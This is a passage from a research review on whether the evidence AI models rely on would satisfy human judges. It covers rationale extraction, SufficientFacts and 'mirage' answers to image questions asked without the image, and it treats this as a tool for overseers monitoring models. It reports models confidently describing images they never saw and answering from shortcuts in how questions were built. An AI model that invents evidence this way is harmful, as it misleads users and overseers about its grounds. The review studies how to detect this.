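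*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) included a baseline of randomly selected words. The researchers built a model that classifies film reviews using only some of the words, and they could set how many it used. They took 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed crowd workers 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of the text, chosen either by the model or at random. Gaps of random length hid how much was missing, and no worker saw the same review twice. The 110 workers guessed whether the full reviews were positive or negative.

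When people saw 10% of a review's text, they matched the model's label 61% of the time with words the model selected and 63% with random words, so the model's selection was no more useful to them than a random sample. Guessing would give about 50%. The model's words became more useful than random ones as the selections grew, and Shen and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off once people saw around 40% of the text. The levelling is clearer for negative reviews than for positive ones, where accuracy was still rising at 50% of the text. The model had labelled every review correctly, so matching its label meant reading the reviewer's opinion correctly, which is a different task from predicting a model that is sometimes wrong.

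Shen and colleagues note that most earlier work on these film reviews extracted only 10 to 30% of the text. A person may reject such a fragment only because it is too short, even if the model didn't use a shortcut. But five words, at most about 4% of a *PALRACE* passage, were enough for most questions about facts. People had chosen those words for other people to use, and the question told readers what to look for. Shen and colleagues tested only film reviews and only words that their own model had selected.

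### Asking for a verdict

The most direct method is to ask people whether the evidence is enough, and they can agree well on this. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, had two annotators judge 250 scientific claims, each paired with evidence that was probably insufficient. The annotators agreed on whether the evidence was insufficient for 94.8% of the pairs. Because most of the evidence was insufficient, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.74. They agreed much less (kappa = 0.363) about the kind of gap, such as whether the evidence was only on the same broad topic or supported part of the claim.

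To give a verdict on whether evidence is enough, people must also notice what is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) argue in *The illusion of information adequacy* that people rarely consider what they might be missing and so assume the information they have is enough. This mistake carries over into their verdicts, but a test that scores their answers can catch it.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, collected expert verdicts on a harder task. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then used two methods to extract its rationales. MaRC searches for a compact selection of text that preserves the prediction and whose removal weakens it. ISR adapts Chrysostomou and Aletras's method for choosing a rationale separately for each text.

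The study used ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. One legal expert read the facts of each case, knowing that the Court had found a violation but not why, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert then read 30 sets of excerpts, chosen by MaRC, ISR and the first expert, without the surrounding text. The second expert judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

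Nine of the ten ISR sets and seven of the ten MaRC sets failed both tests. A failure indicates a sufficiency gap only if the excerpts were enough for the classifier. On the normalised sufficiency score, where higher is better, MaRC averaged 0.61 across the classifier's test set, while ISR averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 for random selections. The expert's rejection of the ISR excerpts therefore reveals little about the classifier's grounds, and the MaRC results are better evidence of a gap.

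Even there, the expert objected mainly to the form of the excerpts. Many were broken snippets, such as "stated that, based", or dates with no event. The MaRC excerpts were longer in total than the first expert's (5,183 tokens versus 3,959), so too little text was not the problem. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages, which kept the order of events clear. An overseer could extend a model's fragments to full sentences before showing them to people, but would then need to retest the model on the longer text.

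Only one expert judged sufficiency, so the study can't show whether experts agree about it. In a preliminary exercise on five other cases, several experts judged whether each fragment gave any support to the outcome. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but able to handle more than two raters), was 0.73 for MaRC fragments and 0.53 for ISR fragments. By majority vote, only 13 of 159 MaRC fragments and 8 of 170 ISR fragments gave any support. Namazov and colleagues later dropped this measure of support because single fragments revealed so little about the outcome.

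### When a system learns how the examples were made

In that preliminary exercise, each expert needed about an hour per case. Verdicts are expensive, so researchers often manufacture examples of insufficient evidence instead. Fact-checking datasets commonly label a claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". To create examples for the last label, dataset builders may attach an empty placeholder to a claim, or an unrelated passage, or a related passage that lacks the decisive fact. (The SufficientFacts annotations take another approach, removing parts of real evidence and asking people about the remainder.)

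Qiu and colleagues showed that this choice can determine what a system learns. They trained fact-checking models on the same supported and refuted claims but varied how they built the "not enough information" examples. Models trained with placeholders learned the shortcut of spotting a placeholder. They recognised other placeholders perfectly but never answered "not enough information" when given related but insufficient passages. This happened with three kinds of model, in all five training runs of each.

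Qiu and colleagues then tested one of these models on 54 related passages that people had confirmed were insufficient:

| How the insufficient training examples were built | Share of the 54 recognised |
|---|---|
| Empty placeholder | 0% |
| Sentences from predictable positions in a document | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% |
| Passages from a cited document, without the decisive evidence | 67.9% |
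| Similar passages found by keyword search | 69.1% |
| A mixture of all five | 91.5% |

After training on the easy examples, the model erred mostly by calling unsupported claims supported. A rater trained this way would therefore wrongly accept fragments that merely share a topic with the answer.

A language model can acquire the same fault. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of the 54 passages, partly because it overused the "not enough information" label. After training with placeholders, it recognised 1.1%. Manufactured labels can also be wrong. Of the 250 pairs the two annotators checked, 10.8% contained evidence that supported or refuted the claim after all.

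### Can language models stand in for human raters?

Jain and Garimella tried to make language models better at judging sufficiency by asking what is missing. Their method, Identify-then-Verify, has three steps:

1. Ask a small language model five times what information the passage lacks.
2. Choose the reply that is most similar in meaning to the others.
3. Ask a larger model, GPT-4o, whether that information really is absent. If GPT-4o finds it in the passage, the verdict is "sufficient". Otherwise, it is "insufficient".

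They repeat the first step because the model's verdict could change from run to run. One passage said that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question was how much the tour had earned. The model rated the passage sufficient in one run and insufficient in another, on the grounds that the total might include other income.

Jain and Garimella compared their method with two simpler ones. The Sufficient Context rater prompts GPT-4o to judge directly whether the passage is enough, and MIGRES prompts a model to answer the question or mark it unanswerable. The table shows how often each method matched the benchmark's label.

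| Benchmark | Sufficient Context rater | MIGRES | Identify-then-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| CouldAsk, BBC questions | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

The new method did best on questions that require several steps or some inference, but worst on the last two benchmarks. Jain and Garimella attribute the poor results to its standard of sufficiency. The method accepted reasonable inferences, such as stress as the answer to the question about teachers, while FaithEval required the text to state the answer. When they told GPT-4o to reject inferences, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD v2 and 90.2% on FaithEval.

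The gain on FaithEval is less impressive than it looks because the part they used contains only questions whose answers are missing, so a rater that always said "insufficient" would score 100%. They also gave the stricter instruction only to their own method. Still, the change shows that an overseer must choose a standard and give it to both people and models. Otherwise, a difference in strictness could look like a sufficiency gap.

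These results don't show that a model can replace human raters, because many of the labels didn't come from human judgments. In HotpotQA, for example, Jain and Garimella created the insufficient cases by deleting the supporting passages, so a rater might do well by noticing that a whole topic is missing.

Direct comparisons with people have had mixed results. Namazov and colleagues tested whether three open models, all now more than two years old, would agree with their legal expert about whether evidence was sufficient. Without examples, the best model reached a kappa of 0.40 and the worst −0.03. The test used only 30 sets of excerpts, so the best model's true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71.

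Newer models have done better on other tasks. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people judged whether sources supported 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. Three model judges agreed with one of these people on 80.4 to 90.2% of a larger set of claims, and with the other on 90.1 to 95.0% of a separate set. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the first person had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement. *EVIDENT* (2026) evaluates agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Its three model judges reached kappas of 0.817 to 0.871 with human labels. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the agent had completed its task, but disagreed more often about whether it had seen the necessary evidence, especially visual evidence.

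A model can show low agreement with people because the human scores barely vary. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rated how thoroughly each step of a legal argument was carried out, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with the human consensus. But the three human annotators gave such similar scores throughout that the model had little variation to match, and their own agreement, corrected for chance, was just 0.09.

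A model that usually agrees with people could still be a poor rater of evidence if it has the same outside knowledge as the model under test. Both might supply the same missing fact from memory, and the rater would accept a fragment of evidence that a person would reject as insufficient. Jain and Garimella found that GPT-4o could answer more than half of the HotpotQA questions without a passage, and they removed those questions before testing. Overseers can apply the same filter to human raters by first asking them each question without evidence and setting aside those they answer correctly.

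## How often do people and models disagree about what is enough?

Models quite often give the right answer from evidence that people find inadequate. The rate depends on which part of the evidence researchers keep. If they search for the smallest fragment that preserves the model's answer, they find such cases almost everywhere. If they delete one phrase, or withhold the image from a question about an image, they find fewer, and the number varies widely between datasets.

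The experiments from 2018 to 2022 tested models that nobody would choose now. They are still useful because they gave people the same fragments as the models, which newer studies rarely do.

### Words and pixels

Feng and colleagues, who cut the hypothesis about two dancing men down to "dancing", also tested crowd workers on shortened inputs. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and used input reduction to shorten the question or hypothesis, leaving the passage, premise or picture whole. One group of workers answered the original versions and another answered the shortened ones.

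| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred to random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| Premise and hypothesis: entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| Premise and hypothesis: neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| Premise and hypothesis: contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| Questions about pictures (VQA) | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The reading scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other scores are percentages correct. The models would score 100% in both columns, because Feng and colleagues started from examples the models answered correctly and stopped each reduction before the answer changed.

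In one example, the question was what Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on, and the answer in the passage was experiments in Colorado Springs. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still picked out the Colorado Springs experiments, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

For the last column, workers saw the original and two shortened versions of equal length, one produced by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random, and chose between the shortened versions. Their choices split almost evenly, so the words that were enough for the model seemed nearly arbitrary to people.

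The size of the gap depends on the answer. People's accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed, probably because "neutral" is also the natural answer when information is missing. On contradictions they still scored 60.6%, nearly twice the one in three expected from guessing, either because the leftover word was informative or because they leaned towards answering "contradiction". Accuracy fell much more on reading questions and entailment.

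Carter and colleagues did the equivalent with pixels, using small photographs in ten categories. For each photograph, they kept only the 5% of pixels that their search masked last. Three networks trained on whole photographs scored 92.5%, 94.8% and 93.3% on these pixels, within half a percentage point of their accuracy on the full photographs. With a random 5% of the pixels, they scored about 10%, which is what guessing would give.

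Four people then tried to classify 100 of the photographs, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They averaged 19.2% accuracy when shown 5% of the pixels, compared with about 94% for people shown whole pictures in an earlier test. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped the participants beat chance, since blue sky points to an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. The participants' accuracy rose steadily when they saw 30% and then 50% of the pixels. The gap between 19.2% and 94% is far too wide to be explained by testing only four people.

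It is less clear that this is a gap between people and machines, because each set of pixels was enough for the network that produced it but rarely for people or other networks. The remnants that a second network of the same design could barely classify were also hard for two networks of other designs, which scored 27.5% and 29.2%, not much better than the people. The comparison is rough because the networks were tested on the whole collection and the people on 100 pictures.

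New networks trained on only the remaining pixels did well even when they had a different design, though the choice of pixels may have revealed some of the answer. On larger photographs, a standard network needed an average of 9% of the image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were patches of sky.

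Both experiments show that such fragments exist for most inputs, not that the models rely on them when they see the whole.

### Fact-checking with a phrase removed

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, made simpler cuts to the evidence. They trained three language models to judge whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. They kept only claims that all three models had judged correctly from the full evidence, then removed a sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date or an adverb, so that the rest still read naturally. Three annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was enough, with instructions to ignore anything they already knew about the subject. They agreed closely (kappa 0.81). The resulting dataset is called SufficientFacts.

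The dataset has 3,000 cases in three equal groups: those where all three models still found the evidence sufficient, those where all three found it insufficient, and those where they disagreed. The table shows how many of each 200 cases the annotators judged to have insufficient evidence.

| Dataset and cut | All three models: enough | Models split | All three models: not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
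| FEVER, sentence | 119 | 137 | 178 |
| FEVER, phrase | 51 | 156 | 200 |
| HoVer, sentence | 156 | 192 | 195 |
| HoVer, phrase | 55 | 151 | 199 |
| VitaminC, phrase | 49 | 187 | 200 |
| **Total out of 1,000** | **430** | **823** | **972** |

People almost always agreed when all three models found the evidence insufficient, but they disagreed in 430 of 1,000 cases when all three found it sufficient. An overseer could therefore trust these models' objections far more than their approval. Even a split among the models was a good sign that evidence was missing.

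Atanasova and colleagues deliberately made the three groups the same size, so the dataset doesn't show how often each situation arises. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 43% of such models' answers rest on inadequate evidence. If all three models still judged the evidence sufficient after 90% of cuts, the gap in the first column would affect about 39% of all cuts (0.9 × 0.43). If they did so after only 30%, it would affect about 13%. The 90% and 30% are hypothetical, and the dataset can't show which is closer to the true rate.

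The 43% is also an unweighted average of five rows, with rates ranging from about 25% for VitaminC to 78% for HoVer sentences. HoVer's claims require a reader to combine several sentences, and the models often failed to detect that one was missing. VitaminC pairs each claim with slightly different versions of the evidence, which probably trained the models to check details.

The type of missing phrase also mattered. The models detected missing dates in 63% of cases but missing adverbs in only 21%. Numbers were the next easiest to detect after dates, and subordinate clauses the next hardest after adverbs. For example, one claim said that Richard Rutowski had "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that Rutowski revised it, which is easy to mistake for full support.

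Atanasova and colleagues assume that the models either relied on patterns in the claims or filled the gap with facts learned in training. These faults are very different, because a model that learned a film's release date in training has some grounds for its answer, even if the evidence no longer states the date. The annotators had to ignore such knowledge, so some of the 430 cases may reflect the rules of the task more than a shortcut by the models.

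Part of the gap came from the models' training. Atanasova and colleagues retrained each model on cut-down evidence that the other two models had both judged insufficient, and labelled it as insufficient. On HoVer, this raised one model's score for recognising insufficient evidence from 58.2 to 75.0 (F1, weighting all labels equally), and its ordinary fact-checking improved slightly.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises *Sufficient Context* (2024), which labelled retrieved passages as sufficient or insufficient for answering a question. Large models tended to answer instead of abstaining when the passage was insufficient. Small models sometimes abstained or made mistakes even when the passage was sufficient.

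### Questions about images that are not there

The most striking recent results come from tests that remove the whole image, leaving only the question's text as the evidence subset. These tests measure whether a model can still answer a question that was written to require the image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models from late 2025 with and without the images on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. They define the mirage score as accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

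Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions such as "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide" and sent them to models with no image. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. For the tissue question, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. These descriptions of missing images, called mirages, can't be distinguished by their wording from descriptions of real images.

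A correct answer without the image is a sufficiency gap only if people would find the text alone insufficient, and anyone may be able to answer some benchmark questions from the text. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. Without the image, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

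Lucky guesses inflate the mirage score. A model that picks at random among five options without seeing the image will be right a fifth of the time, and the score includes these guesses in the accuracy the model keeps without images. To correct for this, the last column below subtracts 20 points from both accuracies before dividing. For the first four rows, the accuracies without images come from the counts that Asadi and colleagues report for individual benchmarks.

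| Model and questions | With image | Without image | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, microscopy (MicroVQA) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, medicine (MedXpertQA) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, microscopy | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, medicine | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5, questions chosen by clinicians | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |

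The headline figure of 70–80% therefore overestimates what models can do without images. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro also don't fit Asadi and colleagues' claim that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every pairing they tested. Still, every model in the table did much better than chance from text alone.

The result for the clinicians' questions is the closest of these to the original check, because people judged the evidence first. However, the clinicians were asked whether the text was enough, while the models had to pick an answer. A doctor forced to choose might also beat 20% by naming the most common disease, without thinking the text settled the question. GPT-5's score fell to 20% when Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had been using clues in the original options.

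Newer models have the same weakness, at least on some tests. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,116 questions with images about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The researchers had removed or rewritten questions that could be answered from text alone. Average accuracy was about 35.5% with the images and 21% without them, so the models kept roughly three fifths of their accuracy. Without the images, the models pointed out that necessary evidence was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of cases. The prompt asked for an answer, which probably discouraged them from objecting.

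*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, working without the test's pictures and videos, passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly by guessing correctly between two possible answers. One task asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly replied that the director was too far away, but it had no basis for saying so. Repeating the question exposes lucky guesses like this, which a benchmark that scores a single attempt can't distinguish from answers based on a real clue in the text.

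The subject area matters at least as much as the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared ten areas, from chest X-rays to scanned documents and video frames. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 point in one area and by 77 points in another, so a single average over such areas is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Why screening missed these questions

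MMMU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks in the *Mirage* study, was created largely by filtering out image questions that text-only models could answer. GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions (48%) correctly without the images, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

Reviewers who screen by hand look for known faults that they can spot in a single question: wording that gives the answer away, wrong options that nobody would choose, or a picture so familiar that no one needs to see it. Other clues are spread over thousands of questions. One answer may be right unusually often after a certain phrasing, or the language model that helped write the questions may have left patterns that another model can detect. Some test questions have also leaked into training data. A reviewer reading one question at a time cannot see any of this, and so will judge the text insufficient.

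Asadi and colleagues showed how much such patterns can raise a model's score. They trained a small language model that can't process images, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On a held-out test set, it outscored every frontier model they tried and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

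This is strong evidence against the benchmark. It reveals much less about radiologists, because the text-only model had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and they had not. The model learned patterns in how the questions were made, which would not help it assess a patient's X-ray without a multiple-choice question. The result also doesn't show that the frontier models used the same patterns.

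Human scores also depend on how researchers collect them. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 100 people answer 960 questions about images online. Participants scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people in the first condition and 6 in the second. Only one of the 101 benchmark reports the researchers examined mentioned a time limit for human participants. Readers can learn little from a claim that a model outperformed people, whether or not the task involves images, unless they know how the people were tested.

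Benchmark designers also commonly screen questions by telling a model that the image is missing, asking it to guess, and discarding the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tested this method by running GPT-5.1 in two modes. In *mirage mode*, they gave it the usual question without the image and didn't mention that one was missing. In *guessing mode*, they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason.

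The model was mostly less accurate when prompted to guess than in mirage mode, where it answered as if an image were present. Mirage mode scored higher in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently in mirage mode and draws on associations it doesn't use when openly guessing. This is plausible but unproven, because the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, and a change of wording can change scores by itself. Whatever the cause, a benchmark screened by guessing will still contain questions that the same model can answer without the image.

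Their remedy, B-Clean, runs every model being compared in mirage mode and removes any question that at least one of them gets right. With three models, this removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Chance accounts for a good part of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The removal rates are well above 49%, but they don't mean that three quarters of the questions were answerable from text.

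B-Clean can also distort the set of questions that remains. With images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, which is below the guessing rate. By removing every question that a model answered correctly from the text alone, B-Clean may have left many questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

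### Why models learn to answer without looking

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to how training rewards a model. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The lowest average penalty that a model can reach with both question and image is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both are known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest penalty is H(A | Q). The difference between them is

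H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information that the image adds for someone who already knows the question. If the question nearly gives the answer away, this is close to zero, and training hardly distinguishes a model that looks from one that doesn't.

Training data also rarely include a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns what to do with one. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on blank and wrong images where the correct response was to decline. The share of such inputs that received mirage answers fell from 45–88% before training to 3–18% afterwards, in all 15 training runs. The trained models also declined to answer about some good images, at rates between 3.5% and 25% in four runs of the same model.

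The experiment shows that training can teach a model to notice a missing image. It doesn't show how often a model without that training ignores an image that is there, which an overseer would most like to know. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of ignored images inside two open models. They compared cases where a model gave nearly the same response with and without the image to cases where it responded that it couldn't answer without one. Simple classifiers could partly distinguish the two kinds of case using the model's internal activity while the image was present.

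Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages occur either when a model answers directly from the text or when it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. If so, cleaning up the questions would help only with the first kind. They present this division as a hypothesis. Their labels are indirect, because a model can reach the same answer twice by different routes.

### When people's evidence is not enough for the model

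People also sometimes find evidence sufficient when models do not. This was rare in SufficientFacts, where annotators found the evidence sufficient in only 28 of the 1,000 cases where all three models found it insufficient. It looks much more common when researchers start from rationales that people have marked.

Carton and colleagues gave four kinds of model the human rationales, meaning the evidence that people had chosen, from six datasets. The most accurate model was RoBERTa, a standard language model at the time. In five of the datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for two much simpler methods, logistic regression and random forests, so RoBERTa was less able to reproduce its answer from them.

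Two of their examples show how this can happen. One claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but left out the album's title, and the rationale scored 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was the annotator's mistake, since the marked words don't identify the album. In the other example, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. People marked those two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the rationale scored 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned the rule people were using.

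The comparison with simpler methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing the human rationales hardly changed the simple methods' confidence either, so they scored very poorly on comprehensiveness. Like the BoolQ model that scored well on random words, they may not have depended on the evidence at all. Removing the rationales cut RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, which suggests that it did use much of what people had marked, along with other words.

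A model can also lose confidence without giving a wrong answer. In four of the six datasets, either the original model or one retrained on rationales was more accurate when given only the rationales than the original model was when given the full text. When a model is less confident given only the evidence a person selected, an overseer should check whether its answer changed and whether the person left something out before treating the case as evidence against the model.

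## Does disagreement about the evidence predict a bad answer?

Disagreement about the evidence is associated with wrong answers in some tasks, but in others an overseer can learn very little from it. No known study has tested the full check on a system in use by applying it to the system's answers and then establishing whether the flagged ones were bad. Existing studies test parts of the check, often with a stand-in for either the people or the model's evidence.

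The check flags an answer if a subset of the evidence is enough for the model to give that answer, but people say the subset does not support it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that reads a radiology report and predicts cancer from the hospital's name because of bias in its training data. The paper argues that the name is still a good rationale to show people, since it reflects what the model learned and helps them see that the diagnosis may be unreliable.

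### Wrong answers and badly grounded answers

The patient in that example may still have cancer. If so, the answer is correct but poorly grounded, which is the kind of answer the check is meant to catch. A study that scores flags by whether the answer was wrong would count this flag as a false alarm.

Most studies score flags this way because it is much easier. They need only the correct answers, whereas a study of bad grounds has to establish what the model relied on and whether that supports the answer. An answer can be correct but badly grounded. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap in ethical judgments. Gemini matched the majority of human annotators nearly as often as Claude did, but its stated reasons differed from people's substantially more. Those stated reasons may not be what drove either model's answers.

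### Do wrong answers have smaller sufficient subsets?

The size of a sufficient subset would be a convenient sign of error because researchers can measure it without asking anyone. Carter and colleagues found that the subsets were smaller on average for images their classifiers got wrong than for images they got right. This was true at every confidence threshold, both for ordinary test photographs and for blurred or otherwise corrupted ones.

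This is surprising because the classifiers were less confident about the images they got wrong. A classifier that starts with low confidence can lose fewer pixels before its confidence drops below the threshold, so its subsets should be larger. Carter and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets contain less that a person would recognise, and that relying on them leads to errors. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised accuracy and made the subsets larger, which fits this explanation.

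The evidence about people is indirect, however, because the experiment showed them only photographs that the networks had classified correctly. It didn't test whether people reject the subsets behind errors more often. A difference in average subset size also doesn't show how well size would identify individual errors.

Another definition of sufficiency reverses the result. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction even if all the other pixels change slightly, by up to 5% for handwritten digits. Correct predictions needed 177 of the 784 pixels on average, and incorrect ones needed 399. The other pixels stay visible under this definition, so the size of the set probably reflects how close the model is to switching to another digit, and it is often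 close when its prediction is wrong.

Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect errors from subset size and confidence together. It was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, on samples where half of the predictions were wrong. Size can help detect errors, but an overseer would first need to use answers already known to be right or wrong to learn whether small or large subsets suggest an error.

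### When the model quotes different evidence from people

The closest test of the rule is in Elbakian and Carton's *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025). They asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote the evidence in a document and then give an answer, using 300 examples from each of five datasets. They measured how much the quotations overlapped with the evidence people marked. The table shows the results for GPT-4, with 1 meaning perfect overlap.

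| Dataset | Task | Overlap when right | Overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Is this comment a personal attack? | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| SciFact | Does an abstract support a scientific claim? | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Evidence Inference | Which treatment worked better? | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a reading question true? | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HealthFC | Does the evidence support a health claim? | 0.37 | 0.29 |

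Low overlap was a strong sign of error in the first two datasets and a weak one in the last two. Gemini's results were similar for WikiAttack and SciFact, but in the other three datasets its overlap scores were almost the same for right and wrong answers. Those scores deserve some caution because the overlap reported for Evidence Inference is higher than is possible given Gemini's average precision and recall, if all three cover the same examples. Precision and recall on that dataset did fall when Gemini was wrong.

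The WikiAttack result may partly be an effect of the scoring. When GPT-4 was wrong, its quotations included 92% of the text people had marked, but only 18% of the quoted text had been marked. This suggests that in most of the errors, GPT-4 called a harmless comment an attack. People mark nothing in a harmless comment, so anything GPT-4 quotes from it counts as a mismatch, and the overlap score adds no information beyond the answer being wrong.

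A person who read the quotation could still have caught such an error. Elbakian and Carton give the example of an invented comment that uses a swear word to praise some barbecue. A moderation system that removes the comment as a personal attack can sound convincing when it explains the decision in its own words, but if it has to quote the whole sentence, readers can see that the comment attacks nobody.

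The rule would miss other errors. In 17 of GPT-4's 41 errors on MultiRC, the model had quoted much of the evidence that people marked, and it still answered wrong when the experimenters pointed that evidence out. If people were asked only whether the evidence is enough to answer the question, they would say yes, and the wrong answer would pass. The rule works better if people say *which* answer the evidence supports, preferably before they see the model's. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people detected fewer errors in a model's reasoning when they agreed with its answer or trusted it.

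Low overlap can also cause false alarms. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 missed much of the evidence that people had marked in 50 cases. In 38 of them, it answered correctly even after the experimenters deleted that evidence. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the documents contained other usable evidence, though the model might also have guessed some answers. Overlap with human evidence is therefore a poor substitute for asking people to judge the evidence the model quoted.

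### Can a model's internal states reveal bad grounds?

Ben-Levi and colleagues' experiment on ignored images concerns what a model bases its answer on, not whether the answer is right. Their probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the main internal pathway of the two models, were right 57–75% of the time on closely matched examples, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the wording of the responses scored 45–67%. The internal activity therefore seems to hold some information that the wording does not, but too little to flag responses reliably.

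Probes of the attention components (the parts of a network that pass information between positions in the input) reached 81%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of many components by its score on the test itself. Another kind of probe reached 97% by comparing the model's activity with and without the image, but the researchers had used much the same comparison to label responses as mirages. An overseer who can run the model without the image could compare its answers directly instead.

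Ben-Levi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini guess whether a person would need the image to answer each question. It guessed that people would have needed the image for 98% of the responses labelled as mirages in one radiology dataset, but for only 50% in MedXpertQA, a harder medical exam. If these guesses are right, the flagging rule would catch nearly all of the labelled responses in the radiology dataset. For the other half in MedXpertQA, the text would be enough for people too, and it may be good grounds for the answer.

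### Sufficient context

Many systems search for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues examined what happens when those passages don't contain enough information. They define context as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the passages.

The definition allows up to four steps of reasoning, but the passages must include every link. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes enough if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

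This definition works on new questions because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But a plausible answer only has to be the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A passage that clearly states the wrong birthplace still counts as sufficient context, so a flagging rule based on this definition would miss the resulting error.

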